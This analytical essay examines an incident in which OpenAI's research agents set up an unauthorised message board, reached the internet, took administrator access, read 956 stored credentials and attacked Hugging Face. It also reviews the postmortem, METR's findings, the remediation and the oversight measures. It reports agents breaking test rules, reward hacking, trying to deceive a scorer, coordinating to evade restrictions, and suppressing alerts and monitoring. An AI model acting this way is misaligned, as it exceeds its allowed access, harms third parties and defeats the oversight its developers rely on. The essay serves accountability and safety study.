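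Around then, an internal team saw an agent using the notes, which OpenAI calls a message board, and forbidden internet access. The report doesn't identify the team or say what it did next or whom it told. While agents had both the board and the internet access, OpenAI trained the model that later led the break-in.

On 27 June a security monitor flagged suspicious activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit software weaknesses. They found that agents were using the internal service as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI gives no reason for this advice and does not say whether anyone more senior reviewed it.

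The service crashed late on 4 July because of heavy use by agents, which had gained administrator access to it the day before. The next day responders opened a security incident, discovered the administrator access, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. By 6 July they had blocked the known weaknesses, brought a rebuilt service online and reported the main flaw to the software's maker.

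OpenAI quickly repaired the fault it had found in the service. But the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although responders had identified it eight days earlier, so the repair did not address how agents worked together to get around restrictions. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. Agents regained internet access 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online, and by that afternoon they had a new message board.

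Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked. OpenAI, a customer, contacted it the next day to ask whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data. At midday on 19 July a monitor flagged activity in OpenAI's own systems, where agents were by then attacking the research network. Responders began stopping the tests five and a half hours later, and in the meantime the agents read 956 stored passwords and keys. On 20 July staff linked the agents to the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI disclosed this the following day.

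### Who knew, and what they did about it

The journalists Metz and Stone reported that OpenAI knew in late May that its models were reaching the internet. The incident report shows that one team knew, but not whether anyone with the power to stop the training did. Mowshowitz (2026) gives a harsher account in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, writing that on several occasions, including in late May, a team saw the message board and decided not to interfere, halt work or tell its superiors. The incident report supports part of this for 27 June, when on-call staff advised against stopping. For May it records only that a team observed the activity. That team may have decided to keep quiet, sent an email nobody answered or done something else.

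OpenAI's publications differ in how much blame the company accepts. The technical report says that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary for general readers published the same day, says they "should have". The summary leaves out the alert of 27 June. The table of key events at the end of the technical report leaves out both that alert and the sighting in May. The table covers technical events, which may explain the omissions, but a reader who relied on it would not learn that staff had twice seen the message board before the incident of 5 July.

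### What OpenAI found

OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour mainly to tasks they could not solve and a lot of time to keep trying. ExploitGym contains 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that reasoned more were also more likely to join the board.

Training had encouraged some of this behaviour by rewarding agents that got the right answer by an unintended route, such as copying a hidden program they had been asked to recreate. AI researchers call exploiting rewards in this way reward hacking. OpenAI found that agents probed off-limits systems increasingly often during one of the training runs that produced the main model.

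OpenAI also found gaps in its safeguards. It had deliberately turned off some protections for the tests, because it couldn't measure how well a model attacks software if the model refuses to do so. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting, and flag signs of misconduct. They covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents but not these tests, although a monitor that only alerts staff would not have distorted the measurement.

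OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible but less impressive than it sounds, because the company had used lessons from the incident to improve the monitors' detection of this kind of behaviour. An earlier page would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it. Staff had already seen the message board more than six weeks before the break-in, and again two weeks before.

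### What OpenAI promised

The plan covers four areas of repair. OpenAI lists most of the work in three of them under "Changes made", although many of the changes are described with "is developing", "is expanding" or "will". The table uses both documents to separate finished changes from those still under way or promised.

| Area | In place by late August, according to OpenAI | Still under way |
|---|---|---|
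| Security of research systems | High-risk work has no internet access beyond a controlled cache, and untrusted code has to run in isolated virtual machines | Tighter network limits for other work, continuous automated attacks on OpenAI's own defences, a tool to halt tests across the company |
| Monitoring of chain of thought | Required for training and tests that use tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the released model that also took part in the break-in; severe alerts page staff day and night | Cover for every model connected to tools, automatic shutdown if nobody answers a page |
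| Alignment, or training models to behave as intended | Some improvements have gone into the next generation of models | Rewards for stopping when a task is impossible, training to distrust other agents' instructions, thresholds for intervening in a training run |
| Incident response | Clearer rules, which the summary says OpenAI has introduced but the technical report treats as unfinished | A protocol for misbehaviour by models |

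The protocol in the last row contains four changes:

- It will define which behaviour staff have to escalate, graded by severity.
- It will set out how they sort and pass on alerts and employees' reports.
- It will specify which teams must take part in a response.
- It will settle who can pause a test, isolate a system, notify outsiders and approve a restart.

These four changes deal most directly with what went wrong in May, June and early July, but they are among the least finished parts of the plan. They are probably also among the cheapest, since they largely involve deciding who should inform whom and who has the authority to stop what. The network and sandbox repairs needed far more engineering, yet OpenAI had completed more of them. Production pressure or a tight budget would not easily explain this. It may have been easier for engineers to rebuild a network than for managers to agree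 on who could overrule them, though nothing in the report confirms this.

Under the action hierarchy hospitals use, the network limits and isolated machines are strong actions, and an escalation protocol is a weaker one. An automatic shutdown would be stronger than the protocol, but OpenAI is still building it.

### No owner, price or date

OpenAI's published plan has few of the details in the invented plant manager's request for $600,000 to replace a relief line, which named an owner, a cost, a completion date and a way to check the work.

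No repair has a named person or team responsible for it, and one of the four changes to incident response is a promise to say which teams are responsible. OpenAI gives no cost figures, saying only that the work has required "substantial engineering effort, at significant cost" and more computing power. None of the unfinished work has a completion date, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of it is late.

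According to the report, an internal group of safety leaders and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board have reviewed the repairs. The security firm CrowdStrike helped validate the findings and suggest improvements. OpenAI will use its own models to attack its defences. The report does not mention any outside body testing whether a finished repair works.

A public report may omit owners and budgets recorded in an internal tracking system, so these gaps don't show that OpenAI failed to assign or fund the work. The company also kept one earlier promise that had no date. According to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), a spokesperson promised in late July to publish a technical report once the review was complete. The report appeared about a month later.

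### The thirty-minute rule

The plan's most precise commitment is on response times. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting worrying activity. For the most severe alerts, responders then have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Such a rule makes stopping the default. On 19 July responders took five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests, and the agents read the 956 passwords and keys less than three hours after the alert. A pause after 30 minutes would have come before the agents read them. The alert came from a different kind of monitor, so the rule as written might not have covered it, but the same deadline would have helped.

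The rule would matter even more in a case like the one on 27 June, when responders knew the alert was genuine and let the test continue. Under the new rule, they should pause the test if the alert counts as one of the most severe, but OpenAI has not finished defining the severity levels for incident response. If staff see a message board as a curiosity and give it a low severity rating, they could follow the rule and still leave the test running.

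OpenAI could check the rule without waiting for another break-in by staging unannounced alerts and publishing how long responders took to pause the work and how often they decided not to. It already plans automated probes of its detection systems and could extend them to the people who respond to alerts.

### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI also let outsiders investigate. METR, a non-profit that studies the capabilities and behaviour of AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to OpenAI for six days over three visits. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. METR reported the results in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

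About 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could deceive it, rather than to steal the answers to the test, as many people had assumed. They had already found a way to produce the answers, but believed the scorer would check how they had got them. OpenAI's version of the test did not make that check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

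OpenAI's plan to reward agents for stopping at an impossible task addresses the problem more directly than hiding the answers more carefully would. METR found that the agents on the board had usually been given an impossible task, and better hiding would not have stopped agents that already had the answers.

The investigation could say much less about the company than about the agents. OpenAI chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts were from 7 July or later. The sighting in May fell outside the period. So did the attack on OpenAI's own network that led to the alert of 19 July. The two sides also agreed to exclude these subjects:

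- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked
- how far the intruders got
- how the behaviour arose in training
- whether it was part of a wider pattern
- how well OpenAI had investigated the incident
- whether its planned repairs were adequate

METR therefore offers no independent view on who ignored which warning, or on whether the action plan will work.

METR's investigators also could not run the main model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident. They had so much text to read that they relied heavily on AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. METR caught the agents making errors and could not rule out that they had misled it. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. It also acknowledges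 that, while drafting and editing the report, it considered whether a difficult experience might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a thorough inquiry should let investigators run every model involved, interview staff, read complete transcripts and search the training data for similar incidents. In its own investigation, METR got many of the transcripts and spoke to nine researchers in some depth, but it had no access to the model and its remit excluded the training. METR still defends narrower early investigations as a way to establish basic facts quickly, and this one did so within about six weeks of the attack.

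### What critics said was missing

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that OpenAI's report omits the instructions it gave the agents and is less technical than the account Hugging Face published in July. METR partly fills the first gap, reporting that OpenAI told each agent to use only one specified weakness and that other approaches would fail. The agents therefore broke test rules they had been given, and a clearer instruction might not have stopped them.

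Mowshowitz complained that OpenAI's report contains almost none of the models' reasoning in their own words and none of its employees' reasoning. The summary and METR's report supply much of the models' reasoning, but the employees' reasoning matters more for judging the repairs. The Rogers Commission asked Brian Russell why he had tried to close the O-ring items, and he answered. Nobody has published a comparable explanation from whoever advised on 27 June that the test could continue. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responds to incidents of this kind, so it may still provide one.

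A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* objected that OpenAI had imposed very restrictive terms and then taken full credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have access and editorial independence like those of the US National Transportation Safety Board, required by law if necessary. Such a body could ask about May and June even if the company objected. Judging by aviation and rail, it still could not make the company fund fixes for the problems it found.

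According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, Hugging Face's chief executive wanted OpenAI to release the details of the attack and provide $100m worth of computing power to help build cyber defences. OpenAI released many of the details, but its report does not mention the computing power.

### Have AI labs normalised deviance?

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue that AI labs are prone to the same drift that Diane Vaughan described at NASA. They illustrate four mechanisms of this drift with the loss of Challenger, the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. They then look for each mechanism in AI labs.

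Under production pressure, people who urge caution have to prove their case. In AI, this pressure comes from competition between labs and between the United States and China. Past success gives false assurance, since each model a lab releases without disaster makes the next release easier to approve. Structural secrecy arises because safety teams, product teams and executives work apart. Independent oversight also weakens, as it did at Boeing, whose own employees did much of the certification work that the regulator was supposed to oversee. AI labs likewise write, apply and enforce their own safety policies.

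Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their argument depends on analogy. They chose the three disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and say the cases show how the mechanisms work, not how often they end in failure. A company with all four mechanisms but no accident would not have qualified. They also concede that "consistency is not proof", and that safety researchers might also leave, and safety policies be rewritten, at companies that were learning.

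Some of the supporting evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. It cites the review by Sedlar and colleagues for consistent evidence of these dynamics in every sector examined, but that review's framework was untested. The Boeing case fits Vaughan's theory poorly. Barkett and colleagues write that Boeing's engineers knew the risks and that commercial pressure overrode their concerns, which is closer to the "amoral calculator" view that Vaughan rejected. If both patterns count as normalisation, the theory can explain almost any bad decision made under time pressure.

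The paper mentions the Hugging Face incident only briefly, as evidence that deceptive models are no longer a hypothetical worry. OpenAI's report is a better test of the theory because it records some of what staff knew before the accident.

The advice of 27 June is the strongest evidence for normalisation, because responders investigated a clear departure from how the tests should run, understood at least part of it and let it continue. OpenAI describes reward hacking as a long-standing problem in all current leading language models, so staff who often saw agents cheat may have taken the message board for another example of it. Several researchers told METR that these models had tended to create unauthorised boards since at least May, although the researchers may have learned this only after the attack.

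Other facts fit a simpler failure to pass on information. The leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the message board, so they can't have come to accept it, and they treated the intrusion they knew about as serious. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, it asked about its own data, which suggests that nobody involved suspected its agents. OpenAI also says this kind of misbehaviour did not fit its existing categories of safety and security incidents. A security team might naturally repair the software and leave the agents' behaviour to somebody else, who in this case may never have heard about it.

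The failure to pass on information is better documented than normalisation. Normalisation needs repetition, as with the O-rings, and OpenAI's report records only one decision to continue, about a week before the service crashed. Vaughan's defenders could cite this failure as evidence too, since structural secrecy is one of her mechanisms, but messages can get lost in an organisation where nobody has grown used to the danger. Normalisation remains possible, and would be much more likely if a log showed that staff had dismissed earlier alerts for the same reason.

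Barkett and colleagues propose a test that nobody has yet carried out. They would follow successive versions of the labs' safety policies to see what prompts the changes. The rules should change when new safety evidence appears if labs are learning, and loosen when a competitor moves ahead if they are drifting.

The two explanations call for different remedies. If warnings failed to reach the right people, OpenAI's four changes to incident response should help once they take effect. If responders had come to think such behaviour harmless, they may rate the next case as minor and never start the new procedure. Barkett and colleagues recommend giving someone outside the managers' chain of command the authority to halt work, and answering safety objections in writing. OpenAI has promised to settle who can pause a test, which could meet the first recommendation, but it has not said who that person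 will be.

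## What AI labs have done and spent since, and who checks

OpenAI did not price any of the repairs in its August plan. Since then, OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have disclosed more about the resources their safety work takes, mostly in weeks, staff and computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* describes the investment as "engineering work, time, and computing resources".

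### What a repair costs a lab

A lab needs computing power both to train a model and to run it, and running it is called inference. Reinforcement learning (RL), a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success, involves both, because the lab has to run the model to produce the attempts. Monitoring the attempts takes more computing power. At OpenAI, detectors check a model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to more powerful and expensive systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) puts the overhead at roughly 20% of the inference computing being monitored. The share varies a lot between jobs and applies only to monitored inference, not to everything OpenAI runs.

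Suppose a lab has 100 units of computing power and uses 40 for inference that it now has to monitor. Monitoring takes another 8. If the lab cannot get more chips, it can take the 8 units from another project or fit the monitors within the original 40. In the second case, monitoring uses nearly 7 units and inference shrinks by a sixth.

Repairs also take up experienced engineers. OpenAI moved staff to security, safety and alignment after the Hugging Face incident but did not say how many. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic first moved dozens of technical employees, mainly from the teams that train and run its models. It then started moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. New hires could not quickly do this work in their place, because the people best placed to secure a training system are often those who built it.

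Delay is probably the largest burden. Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models on research jobs that could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet. Staff examined each job before letting it resume. In mid-August, many jobs involving Astra, a forthcoming model that OpenAI thought might have critical hacking abilities, were still waiting. Amelia Glaese, a vice-president at OpenAI, said that however long the upgrades took, "that's how long people are unable to proceed with their workloads", according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. Safety and alignment jobs moved to the new systems first.

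Most of this does not appear in a budget. Suppose a lab spends $10m a day on staff and computers, and expects its next model to bring in $30m a day. If it pauses training for two weeks and assigns its engineers to repairs, it still spends $140m, so the accounts show no extra cost. But releasing the model two weeks late postpones $420m of sales, and the lab may lose some of those sales if a competitor releases a similar model first. Lost production could likewise be the largest cost of replacing the invented plant's relief line outside a planned shutdown.

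Anthropic's recent decisions suggest that cash may have little to do with whether a lab carries out remediation. The company raised $81bn in a share offering on 19 November, and on 30 November announced that it would delay training its next model, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the six-week delay substantial because the leading American labs are often only a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. A lab could therefore approve a generous safety budget and still leave a repair undone because nobody was willing to interrupt training for it.

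### What the labs have committed

Along with its training delay, Anthropic set a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help develop later ones. CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the wait covers only this use, so staff may use the model for other work in the meantime. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* adds that smaller research projects are continuing during the training delay.

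Outsiders have confirmed very little about the amounts in the table below. METR and Redwood Research, the two non-profits that investigated the Hugging Face attack, also tested OpenAI's monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August. They noted that OpenAI was expanding it at the time, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

| Announced | Commitment | What it applies to | Source | Outside confirmation |
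|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | Two-week training pause | RL on OpenAI's latest models intended for release | OpenAI | None known |
| 18 August | Hold on a training run, still in force on 26 August | OpenAI's largest planned frontier RL run | OpenAI | None known |
| 18 August | About 20% extra computing for monitoring | The inference under monitoring | OpenAI | METR and Redwood saw the expansion; none known for the cost |
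| After 20 September | 11-day halt | Training and testing of OpenAI's most capable models | OpenAI | None known |
| 28 September | Release called off, with no new date | GPT-6.1 Astra | KTVU | The public can see whether the model is available |
| 30 November | Delay of at least six weeks, from November to January | Initial training of Anthropic's next frontier model | CNA | None known |
| 30 November | 14-day wait | Use of Anthropic's new frontier models to develop their successors | CNA | None known |
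| 30 November | More than 100 further staff | Safety and security projects at Anthropic | Mathur | None known |

Most of these commitments are narrower than they sound. OpenAI could continue other kinds of training during the August pause. Anthropic has not said what total its 100 staff are drawn from, so outsiders cannot tell what share of its engineers they represent. Amodei has proposed an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry, at least four times as long as the one his company is trying out.

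Even so, the delays are evidence against the simplest version of the production-pressure argument, that schedules always take priority over safety. OpenAI called off GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns about unauthorised behaviour. Anthropic says that no incident prompted its training delay, and that it will extend the delay if its safety work is not good enough by January. An extension would be better evidence than the announcement, because the company would have put safety ahead of a date it had already moved once.

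Anthropic also says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The figure resembles a count of closed corrective actions. Outsiders can't tell how much safer the systems have become without knowing how serious the issues were and how many others are still open.

Anthropic's earlier promises are a reason to watch what happens next. In 2023 it published a policy under which it would not release a model it judged too risky until it had adequate safeguards. It also promised to define each level of safeguards before reaching the level below it. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released Claude 4 Opus at the third level without publicly defining the fourth in the detail it had promised. Anthropic replied that its current policy did set thresholds for the fourth level, and that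 an October 2024 revision had replaced the original promise, which is similar to a plant manager answering for a missed deadline by saying that the due date was changed.

Amodei argues that Anthropic's record supports him, and says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead over competitors for its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, but thinks that at other times it does not.

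### OpenAI's promises, three months on

OpenAI's progress report of 18 November, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), describes how the company now protects models during research, internal use and public release, and how it requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. Two other OpenAI documents from the autumn cover promises made in August. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, sets out guidelines for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to continue. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes the other, an October publication in which OpenAI tested its monitors against recorded and simulated incidents.

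In the table, "done" means that OpenAI says the measure is in place.

| Promise in August | Position by 18 November | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate jobs that run untrusted code | Models in training have restricted privileges and run inside virtual machines | Done |
| Tighten network limits on research systems | Frontier training has no live internet access | Done, after a failure in September |
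| Attack its own defences continuously | OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to reach the internet, escape, or contact agents they should not | Done |
| Publish details of the monitoring system | The October publication describes tests of it | Done |
| Build a tool to halt work across the company | A central system can stop research jobs within 35 seconds | Done for research |
| Extend monitoring to every model connected to tools | It covers all internal deployments with tools and most other deployments | Mostly done |
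| Require stronger evidence that models behave as intended | OpenAI has introduced safety cases, though in September it called them an "aspirational north star" | Partly done |
| Settle the rules for escalating, pausing and restarting | The September guidelines cover day-to-day operations and the investigation of misbehaviour | At least partly done |
| Involve outside organisations | Four have agreed to carry out assessments | Begun |

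This is a good completion rate for three months, especially compared with the Davis-Besse plant, whose committees deferred its access openings for years. As in August, OpenAI's most complete work is mainly technical.

The central stop system, called Control Room, is the clearest advance. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that every research job involving agents must now have an approved safety case. But the 35 seconds in the title are counted only from the decision to stop a job, whether by a person or an automated monitor. A faster switch would have helped on 19 July but not on 27 June, when on-call staff advised against stopping.

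OpenAI's disclosures show why a measure reported as "done" may not have fixed the problem. On 20 September, a month after the August plan, a research model in training gained limited internet access despite the network controls already in place, by exploiting a configuration flaw in the system that looks up internet addresses. OpenAI responded far more strongly than it had in June, halting training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days. In early October it also reported that agents in use inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A count of monitored models would have included these agents even though they could turn the monitoring off.

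### A repair that nobody outside has checked

The test by METR and Redwood comes closest to an outside check on a particular repair. Each organisation sent one researcher, who worked under escort with access to OpenAI's internal code, documents and some technical staff. The two researchers found several new weaknesses in the monitoring and gave OpenAI a 61-page report. OpenAI says it has since patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood say they have not verified the fixes.

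OpenAI may well have fixed everything, but in a corrective action programme this would count as closure by the owner. The company could easily show whether the fixes work by inviting the same researchers back to repeat the attacks that succeeded. The researchers would need to publish only how many attacks failed the second time, not the methods.

The public knows less than usual about this exercise because METR and Redwood agreed to release only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact. They could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. They expect future evaluations to be more open.

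### The four outside assessors

In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work with the company. They may get more access than most refineries give outsiders. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the assessment, they may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models, and talk to some of the researchers responsible.

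Mowshowitz, as thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms in detail.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI can withhold some information and chooses which staff they meet |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest RL run so far | One run; the two sides have yet to agree the scope of a second assessment, of monitoring |
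| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests for misbehaviour | Six weeks; it cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Mowshowitz points out that none of the four is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. In a training run, METR could come across a weakness that OpenAI had promised to fix, but nobody has asked it to test each repair in the August plan. The published terms also do not include a review of the staff and computing power set aside for the work. Transluce's second assessment, which both sides hope to hold in early 2027, may come closer to checking OpenAI's practices and commitments, because it would look at how test results affect decisions to release a model.

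Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential details but not findings that are merely unfavourable. If an OpenAI employee tells Apollo something important in conversation, Apollo can use it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so. An employee's account of who let the June test continue might therefore never be published, although readers could learn that something was missing.

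NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) judges the programme much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate and that it gives each assessor different terms. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also see the terms as a retreat. They have a grievance against the company, but they worked closely on METR's Hugging Face investigation and know what such access involves. OpenAI says that it is trying to balance deep access with security and confidentiality, and that this is only a first phase.

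*Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Apollo itself has since complained. It quotes Apollo's head of research as saying that OpenAI treated the job as covering "one part of one model's training". EconoTimes, a minor outlet, is the only source for the complaint. If the report is accurate, Apollo may be unable to say whether OpenAI's safeguards work, however well it does the rest of its assessment.

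### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled the public about safety and created a public nuisance by developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), he called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" and blamed a culture that put growth ahead of safety. The state will have to support this production-pressure explanation with evidence in court.

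According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office of more than 80 occasions when its agents had slipped out of its control in tests. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that this is more than the company had disclosed publicly. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) explains that these are cases the company reported itself, not separately confirmed attacks, so the figure does not mean 80 break-ins like the one at Hugging Face. A dated list of the cases, with the response to each, could show whether staff had repeatedly noted the same behaviour and carried on. That pattern would be much stronger evidence of normalised deviance than the single decision of 27 June.

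OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major lab has identified. Its spokesperson said the company had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general. The state accuses the company of stonewalling the investigation. No court has ruled on these claims.

The state wants penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. If a judge counted each of 80 cases as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI defendants, the total would be $400,000. A court might count violations differently, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The most useful remedy for unfinished repairs would be an injunction, an order to change how the company works. A judge could make OpenAI prove that it had completed specific repairs by set dates. OpenAI will have no such duty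 under the lawsuit unless the state wins or the two sides settle on those terms.

### What officials can require

State attorneys general already have some leverage over OpenAI through commitments they secured when it restructured its business. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, argues that these commitments cover the kind of decision OpenAI faced in August, including how soon to resume training after "partial remediation". The group believes OpenAI's non-profit foundation kept full control over such decisions and so must answer for this one. It sees early signs that the foundation's oversight is falling short. OpenAI's November report says that a committee of the foundation's board "may" oversee judgements about whether protections are sufficient. The arrangement gives the foundation a reason to ask for proof of a repair but does not guarantee that it will.

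Laws in California and the European Union also apply to the labs. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly describes how the company meets them, and names California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. It covers how the company assesses and reduces risks such as cyber attacks and loss of control. A document of this kind describes a general method, so proving that a specific fault was repaired would require evidence about that fault, such as the result of a new test.

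The White House accord that the major AI companies signed in September includes independent assessments of their safety controls, and OpenAI says its four assessors help it meet that commitment. An assessor might find an unfinished repair, but the accord is not binding, so nobody can use it to make a company finish or fund it.

Amodei wants Congress to go further. Under his proposal, companies would assess the risks before they train a frontier model or use it internally, and government agencies or licensed testers would examine it. Regulators could block training as well as release. They could refuse to let a training run start until an outside tester had confirmed that a known fault was gone, much as the Columbia investigators wanted an independent authority to do for the shuttle. A lab would then have a strong reason to assign its best engineers to the repair, because it couldn't train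 its next model until the fix was confirmed.
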